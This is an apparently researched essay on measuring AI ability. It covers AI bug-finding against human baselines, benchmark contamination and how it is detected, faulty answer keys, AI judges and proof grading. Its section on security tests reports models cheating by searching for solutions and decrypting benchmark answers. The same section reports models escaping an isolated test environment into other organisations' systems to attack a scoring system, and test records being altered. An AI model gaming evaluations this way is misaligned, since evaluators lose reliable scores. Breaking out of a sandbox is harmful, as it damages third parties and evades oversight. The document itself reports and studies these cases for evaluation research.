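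The inference is stronger for code that people have already searched hard for flaws, such as Firefox. Mozilla attacks it daily with fuzzers and manual inspection, and at least one of the new flaws was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. But Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* notes that the Mythos report called curl one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence, and the model found only one minor flaw there. Many of the 680 open-source projects in Anthropic's count have probably never had a thorough professional audit, so a flaw could survive in them for years without anyone looking for it.

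The number of programs searched also matters, because a system that scans 1,000 projects will find some striking old flaws even if it misses most of the flaws in them. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If that is right, the models' advantage is mainly that they can search more code than elite researchers have time to read.

A later release of curl gives some evidence of what the models missed. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort to examine the program after the May scan led to fixes for 18 flaws, four medium and 14 low, including one that was 25 years old. Even if the flaw that Mythos found was among the 18, this one scan by a leading model had apparently missed most of the others in a program of under 200,000 lines. Some of the people who found them may have used AI, so the result doesn't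 show that unaided humans do better.

Others had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck described an earlier case in which the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and a fair comparison

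A fair field comparison would give people and AI systems the same code and equal budgets. Judges would confirm the reports without knowing who wrote them, and someone would count the flaws each side missed. The ARTEMIS trial gave both sides the same network and ten scored hours, but nobody knew how many flaws the network contained.

The AI Cyber Challenge meets more of these conditions, though no human team took part. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. Each system had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly handmade so that no model could have seen them in training. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the systems together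 found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43.

Because the organisers knew where the flaws were, researchers could later count the misses. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no AI, on the same planted flaws. It found 34. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer couldn't, which with DARPA's total implies this breakdown:

| | Fuzzer found it | Fuzzer missed it |
|---|---|---|
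| At least one team found it | 32 | 22 |
| No team found it | 2 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only four of 23 in Java programs. The teams' advantage came largely from language models, which could work out complicated input formats that random changes rarely produce. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the task showed the systems the recent code change that contained the flaw, which was a strong hint.

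Conditions weren't equal here either. Zhang and colleagues pointed the fuzzer only at the parts of each program that led to a planted flaw, while the AI systems had to search everything and manage their own computers. But the AI systems' total of 54 combines the successes of seven teams. Several systems crashed or stopped partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

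The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. By March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 in real software during a follow-up programme with up to $1.4 million in prizes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA estimated the cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" meant any successful submission, including a patch or a correct assessment of someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $4,500 to $5,000 per distinct flaw, including the cost of patches. Curl's bounty paid about $1,100 per genuine flaw, but that comparison isn't fair either, because bounties don't cover the hours people spend searching without finding a flaw.

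Adding human teams to a contest like this would be fairly simple. Real code is harder, because nobody knows the total number of flaws, but two independent searches can give an estimate of it. If people find n₁ flaws, an AI system finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

total number of flaws ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose people find 40 flaws and the system finds 60, with 20 in common. The system found half of the people's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 120. People therefore missed about 80 and the system about 60. This estimate of the total is too low if people and the system tend to find the same easy flaws, which seems likely.

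Before blind judging, someone would also have to rewrite every report in a common format, because Stenberg finds AI reports easy to recognise by their language, length and detail.

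## Contamination and how it is detected

Contamination is a system's exposure to test questions or their solutions, in training or during the test. It can raise a score without making the system any better at new problems. The AI Cyber Challenge used handmade flaws that no model could have seen in training, but most tests lack this safeguard. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare contamination to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. Outsiders can't tell from the score how it was earned, and they usually can't inspect a language model's training data.

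### How test material reaches a model

Contamination occurs most simply when the training data contains a copy of the benchmark. Many benchmarks are on public websites along with their answers, and developers train models on trillions of words from the web. Developers can search the training data for long runs of words that match the benchmark and delete them, but this misses near-copies such as paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions, which such filters missed, raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

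A developer can also train a model for a particular test without using its questions, for example by generating thousands of problems in the same style. A company with privileged access to the questions can try many versions of a model on them and keep the best, even if it trains none of them on the questions. Suppose 20 equally good versions each have a 25% chance of solving each of 250 problems. If their results are independent, luck alone will put the best version about five percentage points above the average. Finally, an agent with the right tools can look up the answer during the test.

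Keeping the questions secret prevents direct copying but little else. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test built from public material is contaminated from the start. For example, if a security test requires a model to exploit a known flaw, the model's training data may include the advisory and the patch.

Students also practise on past papers, which isn't considered cheating. They sit a different exam, and most of their rivals have practised in the same way, so their rank still compares people with similar preparation. The amount of practice also differs enormously. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three problems of one type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the fourth problem, while the second can solve the next one by something like muscle memory.

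Contamination is hard to separate from skill because experts rely on familiarity too. An experienced olympiad contestant recognises a standard trick at once, and we count that as skill. Whether familiarity should count against a model depends on what its score is supposed to show. It doesn't matter to someone who wants help with similar problems, but it matters a lot if the score is meant as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar mathematics.

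### Contests from before and after training

The AIME, the qualifier for the American olympiad, has new problems every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 problems, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the new 2025 problems. A model that did better on the 2024 problems might have memorised them, but the 2024 contest might also have been easier.

Human results can correct for differences in difficulty between years. The researchers assumed that people at the same percentile in each year were about equally good. In an invented example, a model scores 60% on the 2025 contest, the same as a person at the 95th percentile. People at that percentile scored 67% in 2024, so the model should have scored about 67% that year. If it scored 80%, the difference in difficulty explains about 7 of the 20 extra points, and the other 13 need another explanation.

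Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than expected from the human results. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored nearly 60% higher than expected, which Balunovic and colleagues took as a sign of extreme contamination. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest, which supports contamination as the explanation because training data is less likely to include HMMT's problems.

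The method is imprecise for any one model. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so for a model that solves about 70% of them, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 12 points. The correction also assumes that contests that are harder for people are harder for models, and the 2025 olympiad gave good reason to doubt that. The problems in a new contest may also not be new. The researchers found similar versions of eight 2025 AIME problems and one HMMT problem online. These were mostly easy, and the researchers didn't think the overlap affected the overall results.

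### Rewriting known problems

Changing the numbers in a problem should hurt a model that has memorised the problem more than one that can solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models this way in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their own average on the new versions. About half should have done so if the two sets were no different. The chance of at least 21 doing so would be about one in 2,200 if the models were independent, but they aren't, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the rewritten ones, nearly every model would have done better on them without any contamination. The drop on the new versions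 was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version changes only a few words but requires a different method.

| Model | Original | Simple rewrite | Hard rewrite |
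|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows what memorisation looks like. Some of the 279 problems came from the MATH training set, and the rest came from the test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After a simple rewrite of each problem, that advantage disappeared, and it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. The two best models lost almost nothing on simple rewrites, so they can't have been relying on remembered answers.

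The drops on hard rewrites are more difficult to interpret because those problems are also harder, and a strong student who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them too. To estimate how much of the drop came from memory, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. In one problem, three of ten people seated at a round table are chosen to speak, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting together. The rewrite specifies a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit between the other two. This lowers the answer from 1/12 to 1/36, but Claude sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

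*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) applies the same method to the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. About 10% of its original problems and 13% of its rewritten ones have only two possible answers. Models can get some of these right by guessing, and because the rewritten set has a larger share of them, guessing would hide a little of any drop in accuracy. A larger study, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), rewrote every problem in its Putnam collection in five ways, four that only changed names and one that made a deeper change. On the 518 problems it shares with *Putnam-AXIOM*, the average accuracy of 18 models fell by 2.7 points under one kind of change and by 12.1 points under the other, apparently the deeper one.

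Models can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested about 13 rewordings of each problem and found that, on 67.2% of the problems, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. One failure on a reworded problem is therefore very weak evidence of memorisation. To show memorisation, a study needs a consistent drop in accuracy across many problems, with several rewordings of each.

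### Finishing a truncated question

A more direct test is to give a model the start of a problem and see whether it can produce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question.

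The researchers gave each model the first 60% of every problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%, without seeing the full question. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly. The method also supports the finding about the AIME, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

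This contamination had already misled researchers. Several studies had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded random or wrong answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with freshly generated arithmetic problems, and only rewards for correct answers helped. They concluded that rewarding random or wrong answers had mainly prompted the model to recall what it had memorised. Arithmetic differs from competition problems, so the experiment doesn't rule out every other explanation.

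In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) later measured how often the truncation test gives false alarms, using seven models and 60 AIME problems that most or all of them couldn't have seen. Given the first 60% of a problem or less, the models never completed it exactly, which supports the 54.6% result. Given the first 80%, they completed 8.6%, because many AIME problems end with a short request that is easy to guess, such as "Find m+n". Scoring that accepts close matches also gave false alarms. On MATH-500, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing.

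The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems, but a model that DeepSeek built by training it further completed only 2.6%. DeepSeek's model may have lost the ability to recite the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them, although Anand cautions that this isn't proven. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

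Even a clear positive result doesn't show how many points a model gained from contamination, because it might have solved the problems anyway. Researchers can measure the gain only by contaminating a model on purpose. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports such an experiment with MATH. The contaminated models did disproportionately badly when they had to write long solutions or when the researchers made their word choices more random, so these conditions might help expose contamination. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, far fewer than any leading system. The researchers also suspect that harder problems, such as those in the AIME, need more leaked copies to produce the same gain.

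### Lookup during security tests

Security benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because competitors often post walkthroughs after a capture-the-flag contest ends, sometimes including the flag itself. Tests built from known vulnerabilities have a similar problem because the public fix shows where the flaw was. Training data may include this material, and an agent with internet access can also find it during the test, even if it was published after the model's training ended.

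Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old test records for such cases with an AI tool and checked the results by hand. On Cybench, the benchmark of 40 old contest tasks, they found three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 that depended on solutions found online. That was 0.3% of the records, which they describe as a lower bound. Agents can also find answers without the internet. CAISI once found it had accidentally left a solution in a file they could read.

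*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a later audit, ran 22 newer models on 23 Cybench tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without looking up solutions or taking other improper shortcuts. Improper passes made up about 15% of all attempts, about 50 times CAISI's figure. The newer models were better at searching, and the audit gave them web-search tools without at first telling them not to look for solutions. Strict warnings cut the share of attempts that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

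The 26.1% probably understates what the models can do, because it counts every task with a shortcut as a failure. A model that found the answer online might have solved the task anyway, but finding out requires running it again with the shortcut blocked. According to NIST's *Background*, part of the same write-up as CAISI's findings, Scale AI did roughly this on other benchmarks by blocking the website that hosted many of them, and scores fell by about 15%.

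Professional testers routinely look things up, and CAISI objects only to looking up information that wouldn't exist in the situation the test imitates. Someone attacking a company's network can read about the software it runs, but won't find a published walkthrough of that particular network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat in its security tests, for instance by searching for solutions. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, counting all attempted cheating, whether or not it succeeded. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a score, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Newer models may need less monitoring for cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points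 to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat.

Hiding the answers doesn't always work. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. In July 2026, models taking a security benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The investigators also found that the test's records had been altered, so the records alone would not have been enough to establish what happened. Because benchmark builders can't guarantee that answers will stay hidden during a test, Angulo and colleagues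 want evaluators to report, for each run, whether the model looked up answers.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that its developer, Epoch AI, had kept this quiet until the day of the announcement. An Epoch AI contractor complained about this in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Mathematicians had written problems under strict secrecy and were told not even to email them, but many didn't know that an AI company would receive them.

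Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. It would receive only the questions for those 50, which formed a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else.

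Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder, and Besiroglu thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Some critics wanted the promise in writing, and one contributor doubted anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them. OpenAI said it hadn't used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

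The held-out set that should have settled the matter wasn't ready. Besiroglu had described it as a safeguard that allowed independent checks, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the company was still developing it. Glazer personally believed the 25% score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test.

Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a small gap in scores. If a model solves about 25% of both sets, the difference between its scores on the 50 and the other 250 has a standard error of almost seven points. The gap would have to be about 13 points, or half of o3's score, before it was clearly more than luck. OpenAI could also have experts work out answers to the held-out questions, though that would take them a good deal of time.

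Epoch AI soon tested a smaller model, o3-mini, and got 11% where OpenAI had reported 32%. Glazer attributed OpenAI's higher score to much longer reasoning time. This seems more likely than contamination, because memorised answers should have helped the model in both tests.

Results since then suggest that OpenAI's access wasn't decisive. Epoch AI says OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest tier and trailed GPT-6 Astra by only four problems. Even if OpenAI's access explained all of that gap, it would explain very little of the progress since 2024.

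### How much contamination still explains

Contamination can't explain most of what the best systems now do in mathematics. Leading models beat the top 1% of contestants on 2025 contests held after the models were released. Several systems have since earned full marks on the 2026 olympiad, and one solved nine of First Proof's ten unpublished problems. A model that settles a really open problem, or finds a software flaw that nobody had reported, can't have memorised the answer.

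These results rule out memorised solutions but not familiarity with the methods. Familiarity is an advantage in research, so it would be odd to lower the score because of it. But it makes success on familiar kinds of problems a less reliable guide to success on unfamiliar ones.

Contamination matters much more when a score is close to a human baseline or to another model's score. At its medium effort setting, o3-mini scored 76.7% on the 2025 AIME, while the top 1% of people scored 84.4%. An extra ten points, the low end of what Balunovic and colleagues found for most models on the 2024 contest, would have put o3-mini ahead of them. Scores from before 2025 on GSM8K, MATH and the AIME are not very reliable for comparisons this close.

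Among cybersecurity benchmarks, those made from old contest tasks raise the most doubt about contamination. Few published Cybench scores come with enough detail to show whether a model used real skill, remembered a walkthrough or looked up the answer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination. They had two outside readers examine 41 documents that report or describe AI evaluations, and none of the documents addressed all five.

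New problems soon stop being unseen as newer models come out. Anand could treat the 2025 AIME as unseen for Qwen2.5, but Qwen3 came out after the contest, so Anand had to use the 2026 problems for that model.

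## Wrong answer keys and unreliable grading

New problems protect a test against memorisation, but its scores can still be wrong. A question can be ambiguous, its answer key can be wrong, or a human or automated grader can misjudge a solution even when the key is correct.

### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a web page about the benchmark, carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released the corrected version a month later, with 147 of the original 350 problems changed or removed.

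| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Earlier estimates of FrontierMath's error rate had been far too low. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), an estimated 7% of problems had errors when the benchmark was released. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems, but finding a mistake in a problem that takes an expert days to solve can mean solving it again.

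The low error estimate affected what people concluded about AI. At the time, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, leaving 125 that no model had solved. Epoch AI assumed that 10% of the problems had errors and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for those models. The audit later found 128 faulty problems in the same tiers. These are probably not all the same problems as the 125 unsolved ones, but models may have failed many of the 125 because the problems were faulty. Epoch AI had also run GPT-5 another 100 times on ten of the unsolved problems without success. We would expect this result whether the problems were too hard or the answers on file were wrong.

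Errors can occur in the problem statement, the answer key or the program that checks answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three cases from January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty checking program, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had been right. Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected it and retested the stronger models, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. The third case was a public sample problem whose statement also contained a mistake. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the author had meant to ask a different one.

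When a problem is misstated, models sometimes guess what its author meant. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one problem's author said they had heard of models reaching approximately correct answers, apparently by working out from context what the author had meant to write. A faulty statement can therefore penalise a solver who reads it literally.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores were higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35.4% before the correction and 72.5% after it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the score after the correction at about 75%.

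The corrections could explain most of that near-doubling, but probably not all of it. A score of 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and 41 private problems remained after the removals. If GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem before and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. That is the most extreme case, so luck or different test settings probably contributed too, but the model need not have improved.

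### How a wrong key changes a score

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys wrongly reject correct answers. A solver who is right 95% of the time will score

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%,

provided the bad keys are spread evenly over the problems the solver can and can't do. Even a perfect solver gets only 90%. In general, if a share e of the keys is bad in this way, the measured score is the true score multiplied by 1 − e.

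| True score | Measured score with 10% bad keys |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 60% | 54% |

If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong and wrong solutions never match them, every score falls by a tenth. The ranking stays the same, and the gaps between scores also shrink by a tenth. This is probably why correcting FrontierMath raised scores without changing the ranking much. Its answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so a wrong solution will hardly ever match a wrong key by luck. In a true-or-false test, a wrong key also gives credit for wrong answers. A solver who is right 95% of the time would score 86%, with 85.5 points from right answers and 0.5 from wrong answers that match wrong keys.

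Wrong answer keys have a fairly small effect on a comparison between people and AI if both take the same test. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and a model 95%, and 10% of the keys are wrong and match neither's answers, the model's measured lead is 31.5 points instead of 35. The result can be badly wrong if only one side is graded with the flawed keys. A person who scores 90% on a clean test will seem better than the model, which scores 85.5% on the flawed one despite being right 95% of the time.

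FrontierMath's faulty problems now put humans at a disadvantage in comparisons with AI, because the human teams at MIT took the uncorrected version in 2025. If 42% of their problems were faulty and nobody could earn credit on those, the average team's score of 19% would correspond to about 33% on sound problems (0.19 / 0.58). That is still far below the 87% that Claude Fable 5 scored on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

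Faulty problems can also lower human scores more than model scores. The MIT teams had one afternoon for the whole set, so an hour spent on a question with no valid answer left them an hour less for the other questions. A model has a separate budget for each problem, so time spent on a faulty one doesn't reduce what it has for the rest.

Using AI in the audit may have introduced a small bias. If reviewers look mainly at problems where models disagree with the key, they will find the errors that lowered models' scores but may miss mistakes that the models and the problem's author both made. The corrections would then raise models' scores slightly too much. Epoch AI's human review should have limited this bias. The final 42% was higher than the first AI-assisted estimate, so the reviewers evidently didn't just discard doubtful flags.

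### Omni-MATH and the choice of judge

In FrontierMath, models submit each answer as the output of a short Python function, so a program can compare it with the key. Many benchmarks accept an answer in any form and use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether it matches the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined both the questions and the judge of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems.

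A mathematician went through all the problems twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). Many of the edits only fixed formatting or added missing information, so 14.6% is not the share of wrong answers. The researchers marked 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary answer matching. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 relied on an image and 54 asked for an estimate.

One problem asked for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but had no figure. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the diagram, but the judge marked the response wrong. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned a human contestant 18.44 points out of 20, but it got no credit because it didn't equal the exact value. A third asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared nowhere in the problems of a 2023 contest. Nobody could know this without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly, perhaps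 because they were in its training data.

After setting such problems aside, Ballon and colleagues gave the remaining 4,181 to five models. Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and the more recent GPT-5 mini each graded the answers. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the problem or its answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. It once rejected an answer because a fraction was simplified differently.

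One of the 14 faulty cases asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, the largest being (3, 1) and (1, 3), but m = 9 and n = 2 also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, marked this answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct, so it did worse than the other judge on this case.

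A poor judge model can distort a ranking more than a wrong answer key can, because the key is the same for every model, while a judge's mistakes depend on how each model writes its answers. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one of the five models 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another about four points higher. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. GPT-5's overall score hardly changed, even though the judges disagreed on 8% of its answers, so mistakes in its favour must have roughly cancelled mistakes against it.

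Some AI judges are more reliable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with human markers on 800 short answers. They disagreed on nine, and in eight of those the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. Its mistakes therefore lowered scores slightly, as wrong answer keys do.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

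Even with a correct answer key and reliable grading, a test that checks only final answers can miss flawed reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues had expert judges grade models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored less than 5%, although leading models were already doing well on contests that require only answers.

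Those scores are now out of date. A few months later, human graders working with Luong and colleagues gave o3 52.4% on the same exam and the "heavy" version of Grok 4 76.2%. But the 2025 exam had been public for months by then. On 18 new problems written by olympiad medallists, o3 scored only 15.1%. The new problems may have been harder, or o3 may have seen solutions to the old ones.

Luong and colleagues also tested models on 400 short-answer problems, so readers can directly compare how well the models find answers and write proofs. Human experts graded the proofs in this table.

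| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The advanced proofs are harder than many of the short-answer problems, which accounts for some of the drop. That extra difficulty can't explain why o3 got more than five times as many marks as DeepSeek R1 on advanced proofs when the two were almost level on short answers. The short answers hid this difference because an answer is often much easier to guess, for instance by spotting a pattern in small cases, than to derive.

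Deep Think's large lead warrants some caution because Google used these benchmarks while developing the model. Its score on the new problems (61.1%) was reassuringly close to its score on the whole advanced set, but the new problems were part of the same benchmark.

Since then, the best systems have closed the gap on olympiad problems. Human experts gave full marks to all six of the Claude Opus 5 proofs they read from the 2026 international olympiad. For a model whose proofs nobody has marked, a high score on short answers is still weak evidence that it can write correct proofs.

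### How well automatic graders mark proofs

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called ProofBench to test how well this works. It contains 435 solutions by three models to 145 contest problems. Five people with strong contest records marked the solutions from 0 to 7, with at least two of them marking 41% of the solutions. Even these experts' marks differed by more than one point 12.5% of the time.

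The best automatic grader in the study combined several runs and differed from the experts by an average of 0.93 points. Much depended on what material a grader had. These are the results for single runs of graders based on o3 and GPT-4o:

| Grader | Material provided | Average error | Within one point of experts | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
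| o3 | marking scheme only | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| o3 | neither | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| GPT-4o | solution and marking scheme | 2.20 | 39.7% | +1.82 |
| GPT-4o | neither | 3.00 | 31.9% | +2.61 |

Without a solution or a marking scheme, every grader in the study was too generous. Over the six problems of an international olympiad, a bias of 0.92 points per problem would add about 5.5 points to a total out of 42, and GPT-4o's bias would add nearly 16. These biases were measured on mostly weak proofs, though, and an exam paper that deserves nearly full marks has little room for overmarking.

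The well-equipped o3 grader had almost no bias, but its root-mean-square error was 1.27 points per problem. If the errors are independent, a six-problem total would typically be off by about three points (1.27 × √6), the same margin by which GPT-5 missed a bronze medal in the human-graded test of the 2025 olympiad. The grader is accurate enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but not to award a medal in a close case.

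The human marks are also not fully independent of AI, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable, and were told to credit valid approaches that the schemes missed.

Automatic graders were more useful for choosing between proofs. When Ma and colleagues' grader picked one of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points. Picking the proofs that experts rated highest would have averaged 4.62, while using a simple grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

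Luong and colleagues released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-marked solutions for testing graders. A grader sorts each solution into one of four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. On their proof benchmark, their own proof grader's scores correlated highly with human ones. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right marks, because a grader that gave every solution one point too many would correlate perfectly and still be wrong every time. Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main proof results because they didn't consider automatic graders a perfect substitute.

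Requiring several graders to agree can reduce the risk of an undeserved pass. In Anthropic's olympiad test, a proof counted only if three model graders all accepted it. If each had an independent 20% chance of accepting a flawed proof, all three would do so 0.8% of the time. But language models may well overlook the same gaps, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%. For that reason, it was useful that humans also checked a quarter of the proofs.

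### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean removes the need to trust a grader's reading of a proof. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. The guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how long it is. Whoever runs the check still has to confirm that the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps, which Lean permits with a warning, and no extra axiom that assumes the result.

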